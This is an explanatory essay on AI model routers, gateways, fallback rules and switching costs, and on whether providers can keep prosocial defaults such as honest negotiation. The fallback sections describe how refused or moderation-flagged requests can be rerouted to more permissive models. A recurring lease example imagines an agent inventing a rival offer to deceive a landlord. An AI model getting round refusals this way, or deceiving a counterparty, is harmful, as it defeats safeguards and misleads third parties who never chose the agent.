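# Model routers, switching costs and prosocial defaults in AI agents

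## What routers, agent frameworks and prosocial defaults are

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. The model usually comes from one company and the rest of the agent from another. Whoever runs the agent can therefore replace one company's model with a rival's, often by changing a single setting, and some software now chooses a model for each request. Model developers also train their models to treat people in certain ways, including people who are not customers. If considering other people puts a customer at a disadvantage, the customer can easily switch to a model that does less of it.

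### The supply chain

Sellers of access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly three quarters of a word in English. The customer's software sends text and receives the model's answer over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format that lets one program call on another. The seller bills for text in both directions. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of token: the text the customer sends, the text the model writes, the extra "reasoning" text that some models produce before they answer, and repeated text that the seller has stored from an earlier call. Reasoning tokens usually cost the most and stored ones the least. Sellers quote prices per million tokens. At invented prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, an agent that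 reads 200,000 tokens of emails and contracts and writes 10,000 would cost the customer 75 cents.

Several companies may be involved between a model's training and its use. A provider trains the model and sets its default behavior; Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are providers. A host runs the model for customers. A gateway gives access to many providers' models through one connection and one bill. An application is a product built on the model, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service tool. The buyer is the person or firm that chooses and pays for the agent's model, and is often the application's maker rather than its user. People in the industry often use "provider" to mean a host, so a gateway's count of its providers is not a count of companies that train models.

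One company can have more than one of these roles. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A buyer who moves a Claude model from Amazon's cloud to Google's changes host but not provider, so the model keeps the behaviour Anthropic trained into it. If the buyer switches to a DeepSeek model instead, a different company has decided how the agent should behave.

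Providers have less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters they have published so that any host can run them. Demirer and colleagues found that some of these models had more than 20 hosts, and that in 2025 they cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Other companies can also retrain a published model, so its provider chooses its initial behaviour but has little power to preserve it.

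### Gateways, routers and agent frameworks

Without a gateway, a developer has to write a separate connection for each seller, track its prices and handle its outages. A gateway replaces all this with a single connection. OpenRouter is the best-known example. The web-hosting company Vercel runs another, which adds no markup to token prices and has developers name the model in one line of the request. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also adds no fee to the host's price, according to its *Inference Providers documentation*.

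Louis Vichy and Alex Atallah founded OpenRouter in early 2023. Atallah had earlier co-founded OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 10 million developers and companies. Stripe counts more than 400 models from more than 80 providers in its catalogue. OpenRouter earns a percentage of what its customers spend. Its *Pricing* page lists a fee of 5.5 percent on prepaid credit under the standard plan and 8 percent under the business plan, while large enterprises negotiate their own terms. Customers on either listed plan can instead connect their existing account with a provider, in which case they pay OpenRouter nothing on the first $25,000 of use each month and 5 percent beyond that.

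Stripe, a payments company, announced on 19 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter. Neither company disclosed the price. Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith (2026), in *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter*, reported a price above $7 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) collected competing reports, the highest of which was more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion three months before the announcement. Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase.

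Gateways handle only part of the market. OpenRouter keeps about 5 percent of the spending that passes through it, and SiliconANGLE put its annualised revenue near $50 million in March 2026, which implies roughly $1 billion a year of spending on models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Demirer and colleagues cite, had already estimated business spending on API access at $8.4 billion in mid-2025. Many buyers contract directly with a provider or a cloud company, and many people reach a model only through a subscription app. Evidence from gateways therefore mostly covers developers who have already decided to keep the option of switching.

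A gateway offers a choice of models, and a router is software that decides which one answers each request. As Mills (2026) explains in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, a router is usually meant to send simple queries to a small, cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. OpenRouter has its own automatic router. Mills names TrustedRouter and Factory AI as other companies in the business, and Meta is reportedly building a competitor called Switchboard. A firm can set its router to favour cost, speed, performance, or particular companies that it trusts with its data. Stripe's description of OpenRouter gives a similar list that includes task complexity and reliability. Neither list includes how a model treats people outside the firm. Routers and gateways can also apply a fallback, a rule that sends a request to another model when the first one fails or declines.

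An agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. A model-agnostic framework, such as LangChain, LlamaIndex or Docker Agent, accepts any provider's model. In the settings file shown in Docker's *Vercel AI Gateway* guide, the model's name and the agent's instructions are on separate lines, so a developer can replace the model without touching the instructions. LlamaIndex's *Vercel AI Gateway* guide puts the provider's name and the model's name together in one parameter. Replacing the model leaves the instructions, tools and stored memory in place, but behavior that came from the old model's training rather than the instructions may be lost.

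### Prosocial defaults

A default is what a model does when nobody has told it otherwise. A prosocial default is behaviour that a provider builds in so that the model cooperates with third parties or avoids harming them, even if this might leave the buyer worse off. Third parties are people affected by an agent who neither chose it nor paid for it, including the other side of a deal.

Suppose a small design firm's office lease is about to end, and the firm uses an agent to negotiate the new rent with the landlord by email. The firm is the buyer and the landlord is the third party. The agent could falsely claim that another building has offered the same amount of space for $500 a month less. An agent that is honest by default will press for a lower rent, keep the firm's upper limit to itself and walk away from a bad offer, but it will not invent a competing offer. If the landlord would have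 believed the lie and matched the price, the firm loses $500 a month, which is the private cost of the default.

Anthropic asks for nearly this in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation scenario" without representing that party's interests. The rule for other AI agents is more guarded. Claude should be courteous if the other agent is, and may treat it with suspicion once it shows ill intent.

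Prosocial behaviour can include active help as well as restraint. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should sometimes take the initiative to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes them slightly less helpful to the user. In the lease negotiation, the agent might tell the landlord that the draft contract leaves out a service charge.

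Buyers can change some defaults without changing models. Anthropic lets operators, its term for the companies and individuals who build on its models, adjust default behaviour within its usage policies. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) compares how other providers set these limits. OpenAI has some rules that no customer can override, but lets customers change behaviour those rules don't cover. Google lets developers vary its filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more weight on user control, within legal and safety limits. A buyer who can switch off an unwelcome default with a sentence of instructions has no need to leave over it. Buyers have more reason to leave when the provider won't let them remove a restraint, or when the restraint persists in practice despite their instructions.

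### Why restraint can cost the buyer

Suppose the landlord also has an agent, which could pretend that another tenant is waiting. Each side can now be honest or deceptive. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The table below uses illustrative points, with the firm's payoff first and the landlord's second.

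| | Landlord's agent is candid | Landlord's agent misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm's agent is candid** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm's agent misleads** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the landlord's agent is candid, the firm gets 5 by misleading it and 3 by being candid too. If the landlord's agent misleads, the firm gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by being candid. The firm does better by misleading in both cases, and the landlord can reason the same way. If both do, they get 1 each, perhaps after weeks of bluffing over a lease that neither much likes, when they could have had 3 each by being candid. Economists call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

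By the same numbers, if the firm is honest with a candid landlord, it loses 2 points and the landlord gains 3. If the landlord is deceitful, the firm's honesty loses it 1 point and the landlord gains 4. In both cases, honesty raises the two sides' combined payoff but lowers the firm's. If a share *p* of the firm's counterparts is candid, the firm loses an average of 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* points by being honest. So the temptation to bring in a deceitful agent is greatest where most other agents are honest.

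The argument assumes that the parties meet only once and that neither can tell in advance what sort of agent it is facing. Ao and Wu drop the second assumption. In their model, which has the same ordering of payoffs, people choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and the other side sees the choice before it acts. Visible restraint can persuade some counterparts to cooperate, so the buyer who accepts it may benefit. Much agent work does not resemble the situation in the table. An agent that reformats spreadsheets seldom meets a third party, so the buyer loses nothing from its restraint towards them.

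*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a setting in which people first choose their agents' preferences, and the agents then bargain over the gains from a deal. It warns of a "race to the bottom" in the first step that destroys part of the gains, because people can shape an agent's preferences far more freely than a human representative's. Picking a model is one way to choose an agent's preferences, and a gateway makes that choice quick to change.

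### Switching costs and the question they raise

A switching cost is everything a buyer loses by changing provider, including money, time, established habits and the effort of retesting. Gateways remove much of the work of connecting to a new seller, and Demirer and colleagues credit them with increasing competition for that reason. Other switching costs remain. The design firm may have spent months fitting its instructions to the quirks of one model, and somebody has to check that the replacement reads a lease correctly before it negotiates one. Some buyers have already done part of this adaptation and testing by multihoming, which means using several providers at the same time. They can shift work between providers without leaving any of them.

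Mills concludes that routing turns models into interchangeable commodities. If that is roughly right, can one provider keep its agents considerate of third parties by default when a rival is cheaper or more aggressive? One position is that easy switching erodes this default, because the buyer bears its disadvantages and can now easily move to a model without it. Another is that a provider can keep the default, because those disadvantages are usually small compared with the other reasons for choosing a model, and some buyers want an agent that others can trust. The third is that routers, frameworks or law should set the default, so that it applies whichever model answers the request.

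## How an agent's requests are moved from one model to another

The design firm's lease agent may send dozens of requests to a model in an afternoon to read the landlord's draft contract, compare nearby rents and write emails. Each request specifies a model, so any request can go to a different one. A developer can change the model name by hand, write a fallback rule, let a trained router choose, or assign different jobs within the agent to different models.

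### Manual swaps and shared tool standards

A request to a language model is a structured message that contains the model's name, the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own format for this message, and each publishes a software kit that writes requests in it. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* gives sample code for using both kits with OpenRouter. The developer points the kit at OpenRouter's address instead of the provider's and supplies an OpenRouter key. After that, the developer can move the agent from a Claude model to a GPT model by changing only the model's name in the request.

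Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, based on seven months of the company's own traffic up to April 2026, describes switching between providers at its largest customers as "closer to a config change than to a vendor migration". Vercel sells a product that makes switching easier, and retesting the agent may take much longer than changing the configuration.

An agent's tools also need to keep working when it switches models. If a company has ten tools and five agent applications, and every pairing needs its own connector, developers have to write 50 connectors. With a common standard, they write one for each tool and one for each application, or 15 in all. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard of this kind. A small program called a server describes what a tool can do and what inputs it needs. The agent's software passes that description to the model, the model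 replies with the name of a tool and the inputs, and the agent's software makes the call. Because the model never connects directly to a tool such as the company's mailbox, the company can replace the model without changing the connection.

Anthropic created MCP and on 9 December 2025 gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2025), which announced the move, reported 97 million downloads a month of its developer kits, 10,000 active servers, and support in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The new foundation also began with goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for a file of instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google,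 Microsoft and OpenAI among the top-tier members. In 2026 the foundation announced 97 more members and a new chair of its governing board, David Nalley. OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together on MCP's first official extension, released in January 2026, which lets tools show interactive screens inside an agent's application. Companies that compete to supply the model are therefore jointly maintaining a standard that makes each of them easier to replace.

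### Fallback after a refusal

OpenRouter lets a developer list several models in order of preference. If the first returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next, and it charges for the model that answers. By default, any error can trigger the move. OpenRouter's examples are a request too long for the model, a traffic limit, an outage, and a flag from a content-moderation filter. The first three are technical failures, while a moderation flag means that a safeguard has worked as intended. OpenRouter still passes the flagged request to the next model on the list.

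When one provider refuses a request, the router can in this way send it to another. OpenRouter's first code sample puts a Claude Sonnet model at the top of the list and MythoMax, a small open-weight model derived from Meta's Llama 2, below it. If a filter blocked a request to Claude, the router would send it to MythoMax, whose developer made different decisions about what the model should refuse. This can happen without anyone at the buyer's firm intending it, because a developer who adds a second model to keep the agent running during outages also gives the router somewhere to send requests that the first provider blocks.

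Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a narrower arrangement on its own API. The company's recent models come with safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request because it might, for example, enable a cyberattack or biological harm. A customer can have the API retry a declined request automatically, but only on a Claude model that Anthropic permits. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 as the permitted models for Claude Fable 5.1. In the default mode, Anthropic chooses the substitute according to the type of risk, and if it recommends none, the request stays declined. Anthropic matches safeguards to each model's capability, so it may let a weaker model answer a request that it won't let its strongest model answer.

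The UK AI Security Institute has built this feature into Inspect, its software for testing models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect records which model produced each answer. Without that record, a tester could attribute one model's behaviour to another.

Anthropic controls what its own API does with a refusal, but it can't stop a customer from sending the same text elsewhere. It charges for refusals in some categories, including biological risk, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

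AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* warns customers that the model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models and advises them to treat refusals as a primary response path. It is not known how many refused requests then go to a rival. Vercel found that about 3.5 percent of requests on its gateway succeeded only after a fallback, but it attributes these to errors, traffic limits and timeouts and does not count refusals separately. Some of those retries may also have gone to another host of the same model.

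Fallback is poor at detecting the milder restraint that makes up most prosocial behaviour. If the lease agent leaves out the invented competing offer and sends the landlord an honest email, the gateway treats the request as successful and does not retry it. A polite refusal in an ordinary reply can also count as a success, because OpenRouter's rule responds to errors, not the content of an answer.

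### Learned routing: thresholds and cascades

A learned router makes a prediction about each request before any model answers it. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, set out the basic version for a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. For each request *q*, the router estimates P(*q*), the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. It compares that estimate with a threshold α between 0 and 1:

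*Send q to the strong model if P(q) ≥ α. Otherwise send it to the weak model.*

The buyer sets the threshold, α. A higher α saves money because the router then uses the strong model only when there is more evidence of its advantage.

Suppose the strong model costs $10 per million tokens and the weak one $0.50, and the router sends 30 percent of the traffic to the strong model. If both use the same number of tokens per request, the average cost per million is

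0.30 × $10 + 0.70 × $0.50 = $3.00 + $0.35 = $3.35.

Routing the work costs $3.35, which is $6.65, or about two thirds, less than using the strong model for everything. The strong model still accounts for $3.00 of that cost, so a buyer who wants to save more has to send less work to the strong model. Cutting its share of the work to 20 percent brings the total down to $2.40.

Ong and colleagues trained their routers mainly on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. They added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. They tested the routers on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the strong model and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The best router closed half the quality gap between the models by sending 13.4 percent of requests to GPT-4, whereas random selection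 needed 49 percent. The paper's headline 3.66-fold saving is the ratio of those two figures, so it measures the gain over a random router. On school mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the gain was only about 1.4 to 1.5 times.

A cascade gets an answer from one model before deciding whether to try another. In the cascade described in *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), each request goes to a cheap model first, and a small scoring model rates the reliability of the answer from 0 to 1. If the score clears a threshold, the customer gets that answer. If not, the request moves to the next model on the list. One test was to predict from news headlines whether the price of gold would rise or fall. The cascade accepted an answer from GPT-J, the cheapest model it used, if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37, and finally GPT-4. This cost 80 percent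 less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5 percent more accurate, partly because GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6 percent of all the headlines. The largest saving across the paper's tests was 98 percent.

With the prices above, a cascade that escalates 30 percent of requests costs $0.50 + 0.30 × $10 = $3.50, plus the cost of scoring, because the buyer pays for the weak model on every request. But the cascade can react to what a model has written, including refusals. A scorer trained to recognise correct answers would probably give "I can't help with that" a low score and pass the request on, even where an error-based fallback would have accepted the refusal.

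Routing has since moved into mainstream products. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as commercial examples. Newer routers often choose among many models, and many do so by scoring each model and picking the one with the highest score. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as predicted accuracy minus λ times predicted cost, where λ is the weight the buyer puts on money. With two models, this rule is again a threshold, and the strong model gets the request when its advantage in predicted accuracy exceeds λ times the difference in predicted cost. If the buyer values each dollar per million tokens at two percentage points of accuracy, the $9.50 gap in the example means the strong model's predicted accuracy must be more than 19 points higher.

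The weight given to cost can change which router looks best. *LLMRouter* (2026) ranked eleven routers on general language tasks, and the one that came first on quality alone fell to tenth when cost was weighted most heavily.

Commercial routers don't yet do this job well. Wang and colleagues tested six of them in 14 settings, using 800 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They compared each router with a random choice between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched the router's cost. No router beat the random choice, and the worst fell 10.5 percentage points short. Most sent nearly all the questions from a given source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. Such a router might well send all of the firm's negotiation emails to one model because they look alike.

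In the same study, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Claude Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less. When measured quality is that close, price decides which model is chosen, and a difference in how the two models treat other people has no effect on the choice. However, the study tested single questions with checkable answers, and an agent that changes models halfway through a long task faces extra costs.

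### Dividing one agent's work among several models

A developer can also decide in advance which model does which part of a job. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a design in which a planner breaks the task into steps and an executor carries them out. Planning needs the most reasoning, so the executor can be a smaller, faster model. A third model may check the work, because a different model is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

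Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called "opusplan" that uses an Opus model to plan and a cheaper Sonnet model to execute. Anthropic's *Available models* also lists a separate setting for subagents, the helpers that handle parts of a task for the main agent. Willison (2025) quotes Catherine Wu, the product's manager, on a cheaper combination in which Sonnet 4.5 plans and Haiku 4.5 executes. All of these models come from Anthropic, so a single provider still controls the defaults. A model-agnostic framework lets the developer use a model from a different company for each role.

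Vercel customers that sent more than 10 million requests in April 2026 regularly used 35 models on average, compared with three for those that sent between 1,000 and 10,000. In a typical setup, according to Vercel, a cheap model works out what the user wants, a frontier model does the reasoning, a fast model writes summaries and another reads screenshots. These customers had already chosen to use a gateway, so they are likely to use more models than businesses that buy directly from a provider.

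An agent can also run a cascade at each step. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024) gave each step of a machine-learning project to a free model, Gemini Pro, and called GPT-4 only when the free model kept producing badly formatted replies or repeated the same action too many times. Both tests measure whether the agent is making progress, so a free model that wrote a misleading email in the correct format would pass them.

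A cheaper model can take longer to finish a task. In *RouterWorld* (2026), the small model GPT-OSS-20B generated tokens more than four times as fast as the larger Qwen3-235B. But on ALFWorld, a simulated household, it took a median of 50 steps when most other models needed 15 to 18, and its total time per task was among the longest. Buyers who measure whole tasks therefore have a self-interested reason to pay for a better model.

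In the lease negotiation, an expensive model might plan to request $500 a month off and cite local rents, while a cheap model writes the emails. The landlord reads only what the cheap model wrote. If the plan is to "make a strong case", the cheap model's defaults may determine whether that case includes an invented offer, although experiments are needed to show how agents built from several models behave.

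### What a router's objective leaves out

Routers most often weigh quality, price and speed. *MultiTurnRoute* surveys the signals they use, including token prices, the predicted length of the answer, recent delays and the length of the queue at each server. The finance company Ramp says its router matches every request to "the lowest-cost model that meets your performance needs", and advertises average savings of 40 percent. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) objects that routing decisions depend purely on performance and cost, regardless of how sensitive the data in a request is.

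Here, the buyer or someone standing in for the buyer judges quality. In Chatbot Arena, the person who asked the question votes on the answers, while a benchmark scores them against an answer key. The landlord has no say in either case, so the router's training doesn't account for the landlord's losses.

A router's score for model *i* might be written as

*score = Q − λC − τT*,

where *Q* is predicted quality, *C* is cost, *T* is delay, and λ and τ are the buyer's weights. Suppose two models are equally cheap and fast. One is honest in negotiations and gets the rent reduced 60 percent of the time, while the other bluffs and succeeds 70 percent of the time. If the firm defines quality as a lower rent, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70 and the router picks the bluffer. It has no preference for deceit. It simply has no term for the harm.

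Someone could add a harm term, *H*, to the score. If *H* is the predicted probability of deceiving the landlord and the firm gives it a weight of 0.5, a model that deceives 30 percent of the time loses 0.15. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and the honest model wins. With a weight of 0.2, the deceptive model would score 0.64 and still win. Without a separate term, harm can lower the score through *Q* only if it affects the firm, for example when the firm's reviewers mark deceptive emails down or a lawsuit makes the rent reduction worthless.

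Even a buyer who cares can miss the problem by looking at averages. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, warn that a target for overall quality can hide harm to one segment of the traffic. If negotiation emails make up 2 percent of an agent's requests, a 50-point drop in their quality would lower the average by only one point. *RADE* (2026) proposes that routers weigh the severity of a failure as well as the likelihood of a good answer. That would help third parties only if whoever rates the severity counts their losses.

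### How routers handle safety-relevant requests

Researchers have mostly tested routers on obviously harmful requests, which are easier to score than an agent's behavior in a negotiation. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) gave routers 50 such requests and recorded how often each router chose the stronger of its two models. They tested three of the open-source routers from Ong and colleagues and two commercial ones from Amazon's Bedrock service.

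| Router | Stronger and weaker model | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | GPT-4o, Mistral 7B | 4% |
| BERT classifier (open) | GPT-4o, Mistral 7B | 8% |
| Language-model classifier (open) | GPT-4o, Mistral 7B | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | 10% |

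Two of the open routers sent almost all the harmful requests to Mistral 7B, which complied with them, rather than to GPT-4o, which refused them when they were plainly worded. Random selection would send about half to each model, and nobody had designed the routers to favor the one that complied. Kassem and colleagues found that most of the misdirected requests closely resembled examples in the routers' training data. People who ask for something harmful may vote against a model that refuses, in which case the router would learn that the stronger model has no advantage on such requests, but the researchers did not test this explanation. The models are old and the sample is small. The wide spread in the results suggests that much depends on how a router is trained.

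Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, measured the effect of giving a router a separate score for safety. They ran each of 38,869 requests on 12 open-weight models at 12 limits on answer length. About half the requests were ordinary tasks, and the rest tested what they call security, which includes refusing harmful requests, protecting personal data, avoiding stereotypes and resisting malicious instructions. Models that did well on ordinary tasks often did badly on the security tests. Foundation-Sec-8B, which Cisco built for security work, ranked first on security and ninth on usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on usefulness and ninth on security.

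Their router first estimates *w*, the probability that a request is security-sensitive. It then predicts the usefulness *U* and security *S* of each option and combines them:

*Q = (1 − w)U + wS*, and the router chooses the option with the highest *(1 − μ)Q − μC*.

Here *C* is the cost and μ is the weight the operator gives it. An ordinary question gets a *w* near zero, so the router judges the options almost entirely on usefulness. For a request to build malware, *w* should be near one, so a refusal counts as a good answer.

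Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is the best choice in hindsight. The strongest existing router, which used a single measure of quality, scored 39.1 on security requests and 49.4 on ordinary ones. Their new router scored 72.0 on security requests and was slightly better on ordinary ones, at 52.9. On security tests from sources that neither router had seen in training, the older router fell to 0.3, close to random choice, and the new one fell to 47.3. Much of the new router's drop came from its first step, which identified only 74 percent of the unfamiliar security requests as security requests, so the rest were treated as ordinary work.

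Adding safety to the score evidently changes where requests go, but only for the kinds of harm that someone has labelled. This router would treat the lease agent's request to "negotiate a lower rent" as ordinary work, because the request itself is harmless. Any harm would come from how a particular model carried it out. A router could account for that only if it had data on how each model treats the other side in a negotiation, which this benchmark does not include.

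In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) ask whether sending different requests to different models is necessary. Using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests, they trained routers on some categories of harm and tested them on others. They compared each router with a simpler policy of using the model with the least harmful record in the training categories for every request. Compared with this policy, routing reduced the rate of harmful answers from 23.0 to 22.3 percent with pools of two models, and from 11.3 to 8.2 percent with all 44. In most of the tests, the router sent every request to the same model that the simpler policy chose. Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains because they compared their router with others that ignored security, whereas Bhatti and Vaddina compared theirs with a model already selected for safety.

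A buyer who wants to limit these harms can therefore get most of the benefit by choosing one careful model and staying with it. However, the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. A router that scores only the buyer's results will count those refusals as failed answers and send the work to another model.

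## The case that easy switching wears a prosocial default down

Some economists and AI researchers expect buyers to switch away from careful models manually, as a router that scores only results would, because restraint puts the buyer at a disadvantage and mostly benefits somebody else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied language models that compete for customers, voters and readers. They write that the costs of deception and disinformation are "typically borne by the public rather than the organizations deploying these systems", and they warn of a "race to the bottom", as *An Economy of AI Agents* does. Both works describe an incentive that gateways make easier to act on, though neither is about gateways.

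### Why every buyer has a reason to switch

In the lease game, honesty cost the firm more on average when more of its counterparts were candid. Now suppose many agents each play that game once, in random pairs, and a share *x* of them cooperate by being candid.

A cooperative agent averages 3*x* points per meeting and a selfish one averages 1 + 4*x*, so the selfish agent scores 1 + *x* more.

| Share of agents that cooperate | Cooperative agent earns | Selfish agent earns | Gain from switching | Average over all agents |
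|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gain from switching never falls below 1, so every buyer has a reason to switch. Early switchers earn 5 points a meeting at first, but they lose that as the cooperative agents disappear.

A switching cost can stop the decline in cooperation. If the cost is above 2 points per meeting, nobody switches, even when everyone else cooperates. At 1.5 points, buyers switch only while more than half of the agents cooperate, so the decline stops at 50 percent cooperation. Below 1 point, nothing in the game stops it. On this account, the inconvenience of changing models used to protect third parties by accident, and gateways have removed much of it.

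### When a buyer stays

Outside the game, a buyer has other reasons to stay with a provider. With everything in dollars a month, the buyer stays if

*k* ≤ *s* + *q* + *p* + *w*.

Here *k* is the private cost of the default, *s* is the switching cost, *q* is the value of the provider's quality lead over the best alternative, and *p* is its price advantage. Both *q* and *p* can be negative, *q* if the rival is better and *p* if it is cheaper. Finally, *w* is what the buyer would pay for the restraint itself, out of concern for third parties or a desire for a reputation for fair dealing.

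In this invented example, honest negotiation costs a firm $400 a month. The two providers offer the same quality and price, and the firm would pay nothing for restraint. Switching to the rival costs $6,000, because the firm has to rewrite instructions and retest the agent. If the firm expects to keep the new model for a year, *s* is $500 a month, which is more than $400, so the firm stays. If a gateway and a ready-made set of tests cut the switching cost to $600, *s* falls to $50 a month, and the firm leaves unless the other terms make up the remaining $350.

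Real buyers vary. One of them distrusts the rival with its data, while another has used the rival for years. Economists often handle such variety with a logit model, which converts the typical buyer's net benefit from staying, *d*, into the share of buyers who stay:

*share staying = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/200))*, where *d = s + q + p + w − k*.

The 200, also invented, is a scale in dollars. It means that the value buyers place on their other reasons for preferring one provider has a standard deviation of about $360 a month. With a larger scale, the default would affect the outcome less, because more buyers would choose for those other reasons.

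| Switching cost | Quality lead | Share staying with the $400 default | Share staying if the default cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | 62% | 92% |
| $50 | $0 | 15% | 56% |
| $50 | $500 | 68% | 94% |

Cutting the cost of switching from $500 to $50 lowers the share of buyers who stay from 62 to 15 percent. Some of those buyers would have left anyway, since the share falls from 92 to 56 percent even when the default costs nothing. The biggest change is in the provider's reward for dropping the default. At a switching cost of $500, a provider that drops it keeps about one and a half times as many customers as one that doesn't, compared with nearly four times as many at $50.

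A quality lead worth $500 a month brings the share back up to 68 percent, above its level before switching became cheap. A provider with the best model can therefore keep a costly default. But providers gain and lose such leads, so the default may not last. Wang and colleagues' comparison of a cheap model with an expensive one shows how small a lead can be on some kinds of work.

This argument depends on *k*. If honest negotiation cost the firm $20 a month instead of $400, the default would drive away only 2 or 3 percent of buyers, even with a switching cost of $50. The case for erosion is strongest for agents that bargain, sell or compete, where being considerate can cost significant money. It assumes that aggression is profitable in those settings.

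### Leaving because of the default, and leaving for other reasons

Some buyers leave because of the default itself. The design firm sees that its agent passed up a bluff that would have worked, finds a model that would have tried it, and switches by editing the settings file. The provider has a fair chance of learning why, because customers tend to complain about restrictions they dislike, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The provider can then relax the default or let customers turn it off.

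Other buyers leave for a lower price or a better model and lose the default without noticing. Suppose a firm's agent seldom negotiates, so that *k* is close to zero, and a rival charges $200 a month less. Under the logit formula, 82 percent of such buyers stay if switching costs $500, but only 32 percent stay if it costs $50. None of those who leave are objecting to how the old model behaved. But if the new model bluffs, the landlords it occasionally writes to are worse off, which the firm did not consider when it switched.

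This second route requires no ill will, and routers can automate it. Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026) describes a future in which routing is "a matter of finding the cheapest one that meets a customer's requirements", and lists those requirements as quality, speed and reliability. The provider can't easily respond, because softening the default won't bring back customers who left over price. A provider that misread its losses might soften it anyway. How much business moves this way depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, and third parties lose only if the replacement model treats them worse.

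### How competition can lower a provider's standards

A provider may weaken its own default before many customers have left. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (2004) describes how competition can push even a well-meaning firm to behave less ethically. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct and, as with most things people value, buys more of it when richer. If a rival cuts its costs by unethical means and lowers its prices, the owner has to lower prices too. Profits fall, so the owner spends less on ethical conduct despite valuing it as much as before.

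Shleifer applies this to child labour, corruption, executive pay, earnings manipulation and universities' commercial ventures. The corruption example is the closest to the lease. A firm that bribes its way out of a tax lowers its costs, so its competitors have to pay bribes too. Both the firm and the official gain, so neither has a reason to go to the police. By contrast, an official who demands a bribe for a permit the firm is entitled to raises the firm's costs, which gives it good reason to complain. A bluffing agent is like the tax bribe because the design firm saves on rent, the model's provider keeps a customer, and the landlord may never learn that the competing offer didn't exist.

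Shleifer thinks appeals to conscience work best on firms with money to spare: "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical." His example is Nike, whose brand lets it charge more than its costs, which gives it room to respond to protests over child labour. The nearest equivalent for an AI provider is the margin that comes with a quality lead. Demirer and colleagues found that comparable open-weight models are cheap, so a provider that loses its lead could face severe pressure on that margin. Shleifer doesn't expect consumers to help in time either, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes".

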